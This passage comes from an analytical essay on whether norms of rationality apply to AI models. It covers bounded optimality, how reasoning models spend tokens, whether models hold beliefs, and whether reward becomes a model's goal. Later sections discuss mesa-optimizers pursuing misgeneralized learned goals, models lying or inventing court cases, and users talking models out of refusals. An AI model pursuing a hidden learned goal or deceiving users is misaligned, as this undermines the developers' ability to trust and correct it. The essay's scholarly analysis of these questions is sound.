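The looser standard also allowed them to prove a more general result, which covers tasks whose deadline is unknown. The designer can combine the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, to run one after another. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program will have an answer, whenever the deadline falls, at least as good as a program designed for that deadline would give on the original machine.

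### Biases as a good use of limited resources

Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, both cognitive scientists, applied bounded optimality to people and called this resource-rational analysis. It extends John Anderson's rational analysis, which explains behaviour by the problem it solves. They ask which of the mental strategies a human brain can carry out gives the highest expected utility, after a deduction for the time and attention it uses. A researcher specifies the problem, the available strategies and how much to deduct for each, works out the best strategy, and compares its predictions with what people do.

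One example is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just been thinking about, even if it is irrelevant. Lieder models this as starting from the number and adjusting it step by step. With enough steps the starting point would stop mattering, but each step takes time, and the best number of steps is often so small that the estimate is still biased. The model predicts that people will be more biased when taking longer is penalised more heavily and less biased when errors are, and two experiments confirmed this.

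Another case is the tendency to overestimate how often extreme events happen, such as terrorist attacks and lottery wins. In Lieder's analysis, someone who has time to imagine only a few outcomes before deciding should imagine each one in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its utility is from the average. If a disaster has a 1% chance, but its utility is 100 times as far from the average as the ordinary outcome's, it should come to mind about half the time. The person can then correct for having thought about it so often, but with only a few imagined cases the correction will be incomplete.

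On the resource-rational account, someone who thinks terrorist attacks are common formed that belief by a procedure that serves her well overall. But she is still wrong about the evidence, so her belief is epistemically irrational by Kelly's definition.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends many of the same shortcuts on different grounds. According to his account of ecological rationality, a rule of thumb is rational when it suits the environment where people use it. An example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two options is better. You check the most reliable cue first, and if it favours one option, you choose that option and ignore everything else. If it doesn't, you go on to the next cue.

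Ignoring evidence can look like a bias even when it doesn't change the answer. Suppose there are three yes-or-no cues whose correct weights are 4, 2 and 1. The first cue outweighs the other two together, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as adding up all the weights. If the correct weights were 4, 3 and 2, the second and third cues together could outweigh the first, and ignoring them would sometimes be a mistake. In experimental data that Lieder discusses, people learned to use take-the-best more often in environments that favoured it.

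Gigerenzer also argues that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones. Someone who estimates the weight of every cue from only a few examples will partly be fitting noise. On this view, even a person with unlimited time should sometimes ignore information. Resource-rational explanations of anchoring, by contrast, depend on the time saved.

### Can limits excuse anything?

A critic might object that any behaviour looks optimal if we choose the constraints to fit it. A toaster that can run only one program is bounded-optimal even if it burns the bread, because it can't run a better one. Similarly, if subjects stay closer to the anchor than a psychologist's model predicts, she can decide that each adjustment takes more effort than she had assumed. Resource-rational analysis seems to encourage this, because its last step is to revise the assumptions if the predictions fail. We saw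 the same problem with utility functions, where an observer could always invent a goal that the behaviour maximised.

The usual reply is that researchers should measure the constraints independently of the behaviour they want to explain. Lieder's method allows them to stop revising a model once its assumptions about the mind match the available evidence, even if people still do worse than the model. This means people can fail to meet the standard. In games with risky bets, he and his colleagues found that people were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. The anchoring predictions also covered what would happen when the penalties for taking time and making errors changed, and such predictions can be wrong.

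This reply is weaker where nobody knows what the constraints are. In *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, Musslick and Masís point out that cognitive scientists don't agree on what the limits of the human mind are or why it has them. The brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, yet people can't follow two conversations at once. One explanation is that using the same neural resources for several tasks speeds up learning but makes the tasks interfere with each other. Practice can also change the limits, and it is not obvious that a limitation should excuse someone who could have trained herself out of it.

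A computer's limits are easier to specify, because engineers know how much memory it has and how fast it runs. But someone assessing a trained network still has to decide which machine's limits to judge it against.

### Is training a search for the best program?

One answer is to treat the network's architecture, its fixed layout, as the machine, and each setting of its parameters as a different program the machine can run. Training then looks like a search for the bounded-optimal program, because it adjusts the parameters to improve the average score over a large collection of tasks, whether or not the resulting program is elegant or reasons in a recognisable way.

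Russell and Subramanian proved that, in simple cases, a learner can build a program that is close to bounded-optimal. Suppose that for each possible running time, the learner finds a rule whose expected score is within ε of the best rule with that running time, and estimates that score to within δ. The program it builds from these rules will then, with high probability, score at most ε + 2δ below the bounded-optimal program.

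The result assumes that the learner can find a rule close to the best one, but training a large network through small adjustments isn't guaranteed to end near the best parameters. It also assumes that the tasks stay the same, whereas people use models for tasks that were not in their training. And if we treat the computer chip as the machine instead of the architecture, the set of programs is much larger. A network with the best parameters for its architecture might then be far from optimal, because the same chip could run a better architecture.

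Even a perfect search would find the best program for the training objective rather than for the intended goal. In the birthday example, the program that does best on the training objective is one that guesses the birthday.

There is a similar mismatch over the value of time. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, can compute for longer by writing more. If the reward in training depends only on whether the final answer is right, there is no penalty for using more tokens, up to the maximum length. The reward then favours a program that is slightly more accurate, even if it takes ten times as long.

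According to *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the usual training methods rarely specify how much thinking a problem deserves. Some developers now penalise token use during training. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget for each problem, and that the training of a model called Inkling applied a penalty per token. Without such a penalty, a model that writes pages about an easy sum may do very well on its training objective while wasting the money of whoever pays for the tokens.

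### Do reasoning models spend effort where it pays?

According to *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026), current research on how much computation models should use when answering derives from bounded optimality and metareasoning. Much of the current research is about whether models think longer about harder problems, and on the whole they do. In *GIM* (2026), a set of test questions for language models, essentially every model's token use rose roughly exponentially with the difficulty of the question.

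Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 problems in 30 versions each, with every version needing one more step than the last, and found that most of the models they tested used more tokens as the steps increased. But when they joined two unrelated questions, the models' token use didn't match the total for the two questions asked separately. DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on a squaring problem (1,197) than on a problem that required adding and then squaring (817), and it was right less often on the squaring problem.

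The evidence is mixed on whether models use computation rationally on problems that are too hard for them. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), three earlier reasoning models thought for longer as puzzles became more complex. Past a certain complexity, they failed and used fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. The paper treats this as a limitation, but more computation has little value on a hopeless problem, so giving up early is rational. In *OckBench* (2025), by contrast, models often produced very long reasoning on problems they almost never solved.

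How much more thought a problem deserves depends on how much that thought would improve the answer, so a harder problem doesn't always deserve more. *Think How to Think* (2025) compares a small model with a version of it that reasons at length. The reasoning version's answers were about four times as long on both easy and hard mathematics, but accuracy rose by 5.3% on the easy problems and 22.4% on the hard ones. According to *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), models also keep reasoning long after the point where they first have enough to give the right answer. This is weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because only someone with the answer key can identify that point, and a model without one may have good reason to check its work.

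Many companies let users choose how much effort a model makes. Sun and colleagues tested eight models at different effort settings. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, with no benefit. That extra cost may reflect the user's choice rather than the model's judgement, but models had no consistent advantage over random choice when the researchers let them choose their own setting from a description of the task.

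A simple rule did better. It started every task at the lowest setting and tried again at the highest only if an outside check showed that the first answer was wrong. Compared with always using the highest setting, this cut the median cost by 25.3% on competition mathematics and 41.5% on graduate-level science questions. It also solved at least as many tasks, though it had two attempts at the difficult ones. The rule resembles Russell and Subramanian's sequence of a quick program followed by a slow one. It needs a reliable way to check answers, which many users don't have.

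In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) present more favourable evidence. They gave models records of trials and asked which two variables determined the result. With few variables, the models mostly tested one pair after another. With more, they tended to go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each trial ruled out. They switched less, or not at all, for logical rules under which a trial rules out few pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can learn to use computation sensibly even if nothing in their training rewards them for saving it. However, they didn't show that the models were weighing how much computation each strategy needed, and they acknowledge that the models might instead reason for longer because they have difficulty keeping track of intermediate results.

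Models do much worse when they have to divide a limited token budget among several problems. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) asked 20 models to plan which problems to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each. The models had half as many tokens in total as they had used to attempt all the problems separately. A score of 0 matched attempting the problems in random order, and 1 matched a planner who knew exactly which problems the model could solve and how many tokens each would take. The average score was 0.10 when models could depart from their token allocations and −0.60 when they had to keep to them.

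The negative score is a little unfair, since the random planner didn't have to commit to any allocations. But giving every chosen problem an equal share of the tokens would have closed 57% of the gap between the two scores, so the models' forecasts of how much thinking each problem needed were worse than no forecasts. Models that were better at solving problems were not reliably better at planning.

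In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, most of them fairly small, exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models were shown how many points each question was worth and divided the budget as they went along. They largely worked through the questions in the order they appeared, and the number of points had almost no effect on how much effort a question received. In one set of ten-question exams, about a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed to solve even with a large budget for each. On the 20-question exams, all seven models would have scored higher if they had split the budget equally. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort over more questions, but did not shift it towards the more valuable ones.

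The instructions told these models about the token budget and asked them to maximise their score, so they had reason to ration tokens. By the standard of the exam, they were running a poor program. But their developers probably trained them mostly on one question at a time, where skipping a question or leaving it for later would gain nothing. The same program could be close to the best one for those tasks.

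## Do norms of rationality apply to machine learning models at all?

Bounded optimality applies to every program, including one that has no beliefs, because it depends on the program's score. If a model uses its tokens on the wrong exam questions, we can say without looking inside the model that another program would have scored higher. The criticism that a model has contradictory beliefs, however, can be right only if the model has beliefs.

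The criticism about scores uses "rational" in the deflationary sense, which ignores how a system gets its results. The criticism about beliefs uses the representational sense, which takes this into account. Hofweber and colleagues point out that any intelligent system that works properly is trivially rational in the deflationary sense. The same system might not be rational at all in the representational sense, because it might have no beliefs or other states that represent the world. It could produce good answers by multiplying matrices that represent nothing.

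The difference matters in practice because we predict what people will do largely by working out what they believe and want, and this method could mislead us about a system whose behaviour has some other explanation.

### Why pretraining alone might not produce beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues reject a quick argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that a model can tell you that Paris is the capital of France, so it knows this, and nobody can know something without believing it. They reply that we can learn from things that know nothing. Tracks in the snow, for example, can show us which animals have passed.

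They then argue that a model with no training beyond pretraining has no beliefs. The argument has five steps:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If you believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant and you aren't, your belief is defective, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. If you only imagine it, nothing has gone wrong.
2. The standard for a machine learning model's internal states comes from what the model is supposed to do. A state is correct if it helps the model do this, and defective if it gets in the way.
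3. A purely pretrained model is supposed to give each possible next token the probability that its training text supports, and nothing else.
4. Its states therefore answer to the training text and not to the truth, so none of them is a belief.
5. Coherence norms bind beliefs because beliefs aim at truth. A model without beliefs doesn't break these norms, however inconsistent its output is.

This argument is compatible with the view that the model's states represent the world. Suppose much of the training text repeats the myth that Napoleon was unusually short. A state that represents him as short is false, but it does what it is supposed to do, which is to help the model predict that text. The same applies to a model that has built a whole picture of the world to aid prediction. An inaccurate picture might be simpler and predict the text better, and even an accurate one would count as correct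 only because it predicted well.

Hofweber and colleagues also argue that people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, while language models learn from text, in which people constantly contradict one another. Witnesses may disagree about whether a suspect was in the bar, but he was either there or he wasn't, so anyone trying to represent the world should avoid contradicting herself. If a model's task is to capture the text, requiring it to be coherent conflicts with that task. They think a model pretrained on sufficiently incoherent text could well have a credence above 50% in both a claim and its negation.

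Predicting incoherent text may give a model no reason to have a coherent picture of the world, but it doesn't require an incoherent one. A court reporter doesn't contradict herself when she predicts that one lawyer will call the defendant guilty and the other will call him innocent. A model could likewise predict incoherent text by keeping track of who tends to say what.

### How a model might come to aim at truth

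Developers train most chatbots well beyond this stage, so the argument doesn't settle whether chatbots have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways in which a model's states could acquire truth as their standard:

- **Post-training for truthfulness** (they call it fine-tuning). When human raters reward truthful answers, training adjusts the model's states for their contribution to truthfulness as well as to prediction.
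- **Perceptual grounding.** A camera could feed images to the model so that its states respond to what is in front of it, much as our beliefs respond to what we see.
- **Text selected for truth.** Developers could train a model only on text they had chosen because it was true. It isn't enough for the text to happen to be true, because the standard depends on what the states are for.

Coherence norms then follow, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true and at least one must fall short of the standard for belief. On this account, a chatbot with the right post-training is bound by the same coherence norms as a person, while the pretrained model it came from was arational.

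### Putting a number on a model's beliefs

Some coherence norms concern credences, and it isn't obvious what a language model's credence would be. The model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to claims, and these probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next. Hofweber and colleagues propose to find the model's credence in a claim by asking it whether the claim is true. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection.

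For a claim p, take the question "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability the model gives to every way of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" or "indeed", and let ds(p) be the total for every way of dissenting. The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Dividing by the sum leaves out replies that are neither, such as a statement that an AI model can't discuss the matter. Here are three questions with made-up probabilities:

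| Is it the case that... | Assent | Dissent | Anything else | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia? | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Adam Kalai was born in autumn? | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

The two credences about Canberra add up to 1.2, so they are incoherent. The formula is meant to allow this, because if the definition of credence guaranteed coherence, no model could violate the norm of coherence.

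To explain why the model ought to do better, Hofweber and colleagues borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. It uses the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. If Canberra is the capital, the model's credences score (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34. If it isn't, they score 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in either case. Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences, unlike coherent ones, can always be replaced by credences that score better whatever the facts are. So a model has this reason to make its credences coherent if it aims at accuracy, but not otherwise.

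The third row shows a problem with leaving out evasions. The model almost always avoids the question, perhaps by replying that it doesn't know, yet the formula gives it a higher credence here than for Canberra. If "I don't know" expresses uncertainty, the formula discards the best evidence of the model's attitude.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that lying limits the formula. It measures what they call revealed belief, so it will be wrong about any model that answers contrary to what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, takes a model to hold a belief when its answers are consistent across related questions, and identifies a lie as a statement that conflicts with that belief. This helps with a model that lies only occasionally, but not with one that lies consistently.

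The formula also gives a number for any model that can continue a question, including a purely pretrained one. That number may only estimate how often people answer yes to the question. We can treat it as the strength of a belief if we already have grounds for thinking the model has one.

Hofweber and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to norms about changing one's mind, such as the rule that credences should follow Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. People get evidence by perceiving things or hearing from others, and the researchers see no clear equivalent for current language models. When developers retrain or edit a model, they change its beliefs from outside, and the model doesn't reason its way to the new ones. But a chatbot can read a document or search results that a user gives it, which looks a lot like hearing from others.

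### Do raters reward truth?

Raters can only reward what they think is true. If a rater believes the myth that Napoleon was short, she will reward the model for repeating it, and the state that represents him as short will have produced the answer she rewarded. Post-training might therefore hold a model's states to the standard of agreeing with the raters. Hofweber and colleagues raise this doubt and leave it open, but they note that a similar one arises for people. Our eyes show us how things appear, and we don't usually conclude that our beliefs aim only at appearances.

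The comparison is limited. Someone who thinks a straight stick is bent because it looks that way in water can pull it out and look again. A model in training can't check a rating against Napoleon's actual height, and more ratings from people who believe the myth that he was short will only reinforce the mistake. Ratings also reward qualities such as concision and elegance, so a state that makes answers sound elegant contributes to the reward whether or not it is true.

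Whether norms of rationality apply to a model depends partly on whether the standard for judging its states comes from the intended goal or from the training objective. Developers may hire raters to encourage truthful answers, but training adjusts the model's parameters according to the raters' approval. The goal and the objective are closer in mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can reward a correct answer regardless of what anyone believes. But such checks usually cover only the final answer and a narrow range of subjects.

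*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the more radical objection that post-training still teaches a model which tokens to produce, so any beliefs it has are about the statistical relations between tokens, not about France or Napoleon. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that objections of this kind confuse the training objective with the mechanism the model uses to meet it. If the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of what the text describes, training for prediction may produce states that are about the world.

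That is a good reply to the claim that a model's states could only be about tokens. It doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues, who already grant that a pretrained model may represent the world and deny only that truth is the standard for its representations. Sekatskaya would also reject their requirement that truth be the standard. She is a functionalist, so she thinks a state is a belief if it plays the causal role that beliefs play, whatever the state is for.

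### Can a training history settle what a state is for?

Suppose two developers train identical models on the same encyclopedia. One chose it because its articles were true, while the other chose it because it was free and didn't care whether it was true. The models end up with the same parameters and will always behave the same way. But on the account above, the first developer's model may have beliefs and the second's does not.

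This result is odd but has some precedent. A common view in the philosophy of biology is that the heart is for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. If so, history does determine what some things are for. But pumping blood affected which hearts got passed on, whereas the first developer's interest in truth did not affect her model's parameters. The case for appealing to history is stronger in post-training, where rewards for truthful answers change the model.

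Even when a state's history gives it the job of being true, that doesn't seem to be enough to make it a belief. A car's petrol gauge has the job of representing how much petrol is in the tank, so it is defective if it shows full when the tank is empty. Nobody thinks the gauge believes the tank is full. If a car had two petrol gauges that gave different readings, at least one would be faulty, but the car wouldn't be irrational.

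A fuel gauge seems to lack beliefs because its reading has so few effects. A driver who believes the tank is full will pass a petrol station, bet on reaching the coast, and be surprised when the engine stops. Her belief can combine with her desires and other beliefs to affect many different decisions. This suggests judging whether a model has beliefs by the effects its states have now instead of how they came about.

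### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds a view of this kind. We take the intentional stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is often to ask what a good player who wanted to win would do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, a system needs no particular history to have beliefs, so the two encyclopedia models either both have beliefs or both lack them.

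In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) devised a test of whether language models are predictable in this way. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. A model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which version of a social science experiment would give the higher result. They gave the model 16 different prompts for each case, three asking how likely something was and thirteen asking for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

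If the model acts on a belief, one number per case, representing its degree of belief, should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred this number from the answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions ranked cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Using two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

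They also presented the same decision in different ways. An instruction to act if the probability is above a third is equivalent, for someone maximising expected points, to an offer of a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often wanted a higher probability when the decision took the form of a bet, but the strongest models treated the two almost alike. (A later section looks at how coherent models' probabilities and preferences are in general.)

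Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also tested only single decisions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it can be much harder to attribute beliefs to language models than to people or animals, because what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model says the earth is flat after reading a story about a flat-earther, we could interpret this as either a new belief or role-play.

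Deciding what has the belief is also difficult. For two of the models, Smolin and Wilder generated five pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So two conversations with the same model about the same patient can lead to different credences.

In the birthday example, the three different dates look incoherent if the believer is the model as a whole. But if each conversation has its own beliefs, and the three attempts were separate conversations, the dates are no more incoherent than the guesses of three people who disagree. Each guess would still be unsupported by evidence, but a believer would be incoherent only if its beliefs conflicted within one conversation.

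On Dennett's intentional stance, a system can be irrational now and then only if it is rational most of the time. A system so incoherent that it was hard to predict by treating it as rational would have no beliefs, so it would be arational. For Hofweber and colleagues, by contrast, a hopelessly incoherent model would be irrational if it had the right post-training. On Dennett's view, the weakest models Smolin and Wilder tested may have been too inconsistent to count as irrational.

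### Are chatbots indifferent to truth?

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshitting. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Michael Townsen Hicks and two co-authors have argued that ChatGPT is a bullshitter in this sense. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which is produced without that intention. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, since a system with no attitudes has no concern for truth. *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential* (Fisher 2024) discusses their argument.

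Fisher replies that the wind has no concern for truth either, but it doesn't bullshit when it makes a sound like "shhh" in the trees, because it isn't a speaker. A language model without intentions may not be a speaker either. To avoid this problem, she suggests defining a model as bullshitting if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true.

This means that a model can bullshit but need not. In October 2023 Fisher gave ChatGPT a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it produced a detailed story about the fall and the onlookers' laughter. In November it responded to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to her that the system had started checking its answers, but that is only a guess about the cause. New training might have made a denial more probable without adding any check.

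*The Polite Liar* (2025) instead places the indifference to truth in the reward. It argues that any process that rewards assertions for sounding convincing, regardless of accuracy, produces bullshit, even if there is no bullshitter. This may accurately describe some training, but not training that rewards only correct answers.

A system may have beliefs even if it is indifferent to whether what it says is true. Fisher's example of a bullshitter is a visiting politician who announces that the people are what make this town wonderful. He doesn't know or care whether this is so, but he has plenty of beliefs, and they ought to be coherent and well supported. A chatbot could likewise have internal states that track the truth fairly well but give answers that don't always depend on them. Norms of belief would then apply to those states, and its unsupported answers would be faults of honesty rather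 than belief.

### Can a system built by optimisation respond to norms?

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that post-training can't make a model subject to norms, because optimisation is incompatible with being governed by norms. In Sarma's view, a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute, whatever it could gain by crossing them, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. The signal to stop must come from outside the reasoning it interrupts, since faulty reasoning can't be relied on to detect its own faults.

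Sarma argues that training on human ratings rules out both. It combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single reward. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. The system also can't really stop, because a refusal is just another output that scores well. She compares an autopilot, which keeps calculating when its readings contradict each other, with a human pilot, who stops relying on them because continuing would be impermissible. She concludes that language models are instruments. In a well-known American case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In her view, the system had broken no norm and was working as designed.

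The obvious objection is that people are products of natural selection, which favours whatever helps organisms reproduce. Sarma answers that evolution shaped our minds but doesn't control each of our thoughts. It gave us mechanisms that work by their own logic, and some of these can override the pursuit of reward. But a defender of language models can say the same about training. A reward shapes the parameters, but the finished model doesn't use the reward when it answers a question. (The next section discusses whether the model nevertheless has the training objective as its own goal.) Sarma's argument about the reward doesn't rule out that training has produced a mechanism that reliably stops the model from crossing some boundary. However, users have easily talked models out of refusing, which is some evidence for her view.

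Her first condition is also hard to accept as a general account of norms. An agent that won't cross a boundary for any gain has values that don't fit on a single scale. Anyone who satisfied all four axioms of expected utility would therefore fail the condition, so the ideal agent of economics would be an instrument too. Many norms also require weighing. A juror who ought to follow the evidence has to balance one witness against another, and any piece of testimony can be outweighed. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes adding a separate module for moral reasoning to AI systems. It argues that reasons have an advantage over rigid rules because a stronger reason can override a weaker one without eliminating it. The paper still gives Sarma some support, since it holds that purely reward-based methods can't supply this kind of justification.

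Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also denies that norms bind language models, but he bases this on their social standing rather than on how they work. He follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making an assertion means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and hold you to. Being bound by norms means having a place in this practice, where you must give reasons when asked and bear the consequences if you have none. On this view, no experiment on a model could show that norms bind it, just as no examination of someone's body could show that she is a judge. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a place.

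This is plausible for norms of assertion. If a chatbot invents a court case, the lawyer who cites it has to answer to the judge. It is less plausible for norms of belief. A castaway who believes both that the island is inhabited and that it isn't has made a mistake, even though nobody is there to hold him accountable. Fenoglio could reply that the castaway learned to reason among other people, but a language model also learned from other people, through their writing.

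Sekatskaya disagrees, arguing that current models respond to reasons to some degree. She uses a standard that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for free will and responsibility. An agent is weakly reasons-responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. Her evidence is that developers train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. If a user asks for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel, no fixed rule determines how much of the truth to tell, so the model has to work out what matters in the situation.

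The standard is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. If you tell a chatbot that you are allergic to penicillin, it will suggest a different antibiotic, but so will a simple program that looks up allergies in a table. The chatbot can take a wider range of reasons into account, including ones that nobody anticipated, though its grasp of them can be uneven. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent about inferences as basic as the one from "you must" to "you may". Sekatskaya also suggests that a system that can respond to a user's reasons might equally respond to its own, but this assumes that it has aims of its own that give it reasons.

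Her standard gives a more definite verdict on the birthday case than the other accounts do. The instruction to answer only if it knew gave the model a good reason not to guess. If no wording of that instruction and no penalty for a wrong date would have led the model to decline, then it can't respond to this reason, and it was not irrational to guess. If it would have declined after a sterner warning, then it can respond to the reason, and it failed to do so when it answered 3 July.

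## Is the training objective the model's own goal?

The argument that a chatbot is rational to guess a birthday, because guesses scored better in training, assumes that the chatbot is trying to get a good score. People often say that a trained model "optimises its objective", but they can mean three things by it:

1. Training adjusted the model to improve its score.
2. The model does in fact score highly.
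3. The model aims at a high score, and acts as it does in order to get one.

Suppose a school picks its quiz team by exam marks. One member gets top marks because she loves history and reads about it constantly, but she doesn't care about the marks themselves. If she spends the night before an exam reading about a period that won't come up, she may lose marks, but she is still pursuing her own goals. A teammate who cares only about marks would be irrational to do the same.

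We can judge a model's instrumental rationality by its training score only if the model aims to score well. If training selected the model for its score without giving it that aim, a low-scoring answer may disappoint the developers without being a bad means to any goal the model has.

### What a reward does to a model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Take a game character with a single parameter, θ, that goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise goes left. When θ is 0, it goes each way half the time. Suppose it goes right and reaches a coin worth 10. A common type of algorithm, called a policy-gradient method, then increases θ by

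step size × reward × (1 − p),

where 1 − p is how fast the logarithm of p rises with θ. With a step size of 0.1, the increase is 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the chance of going right from 50% to 62%. A second rewarded trip raises it to 71%. Without a coin the reward would have been 0 and θ would have stayed the same. Real networks have far more parameters, and the algorithm strengthens a whole series of moves that led to the reward, but the principle is similar.

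The reward appears in this calculation only as a multiplier, and the character doesn't observe it. The update only makes the character go right more often and doesn't give it a desire for the reward.

Some AI safety researchers argue that reward shapes a model without becoming what the model wants. For example, someone might train a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the button is pressed, so the updates strengthen the computations that deal with them. When the robot later finds out what the button does, its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. If it has come to want tidy rooms, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so could train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

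Training selects for robots that get a lot of reward, but those robots need not seek reward. Training selects just as strongly for robots that seek something that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, robots that seek red objects do as well as robots that seek reward.

This argument is only about policy-gradient methods. A program that contains the reward function and searches for the action with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the argument fails even for policy-gradient methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces a model that learns as it goes. Such a model might look for signs of reward to work out what to do next. Also, unlike the robot, language models know about reward before reinforcement learning starts, because they have read about it in pretraining. If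 a model already reasons about what will earn reward, training can strengthen that reasoning. A leading defender of the argument now accepts this point, but still expects that ordinary training won't produce models that mainly pursue reward.

Even if any goal can be written as a reward, it doesn't follow that a system trained on a particular reward has that reward as its goal. Reinforcement learning researchers often describe every goal as reward maximisation, which can make it seem that their methods must produce reward-seekers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the "reward hypothesis", the idea that all goals can be described this way, among the dogmas the field should question. de Font Reaulx finds a similar tension in theories that explain human behaviour by reward. These theories require reward to be both a simple signal that updates us and something we try to achieve,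 and one thing may not be able to do both.

### Models that search for plans themselves

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper contrasts this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but does no searching itself. Most image classifiers don't search in this way either, even though training has made their error very low.

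However, training could produce a network that runs its own search. If planning helps with the task, the training algorithm may find parameters that make the network predict the results of several plans and pick the best. The training algorithm then searches through parameters, while the network searches through plans when it runs, and the two searches can have different objectives. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of its search is a learned goal in the strictest sense.

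Suppose developers train a network to find the door in each of many mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. Searching for doors and searching for red things would earn the same reward. If the developers then put the network in a maze with a blue door and a red chair, it might plan an excellent route to the chair. That route would be a good way to reach something red, which is the goal the network learned, but it would be useless for the training objective of finding the door.

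A model like this would be the clearest candidate for instrumental irrationality, because we could compare the plan it chose with what it was searching for. But the paper doesn't show that current models work this way, and leaves open whether a system must search to have a coherent goal.

### The comparison with evolution

Selecting for one thing can produce a desire for something else. Evolution, for example, favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but most of us care more about food, friends and love than about how many descendants we have. One reason may be that these goals are easier to learn. A person can find out several times a day whether she has eaten well, but it takes decades to find out how many descendants she will have.

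Natural selection favoured reproductive success in humans, but hardly anyone thinks people who use contraception are irrational for reducing theirs. If selection for a score made that score our goal, they would be defeating their own purposes. So in at least one case, we don't judge a creature's rationality by the quantity that selection favoured.

People disagree about how much the comparison with evolution tells us about AI. The learned-optimisation paper itself calls it only an "evocative analogy" that wouldn't survive intense scrutiny. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* draws the comparison differently. Evolution built the brain's learning algorithm and reward signals, and learning within a person's lifetime then forms her desires. On this view, a trained model's relation to its reward is more like our relation to the reward signals in our brains than our relation to our genes.

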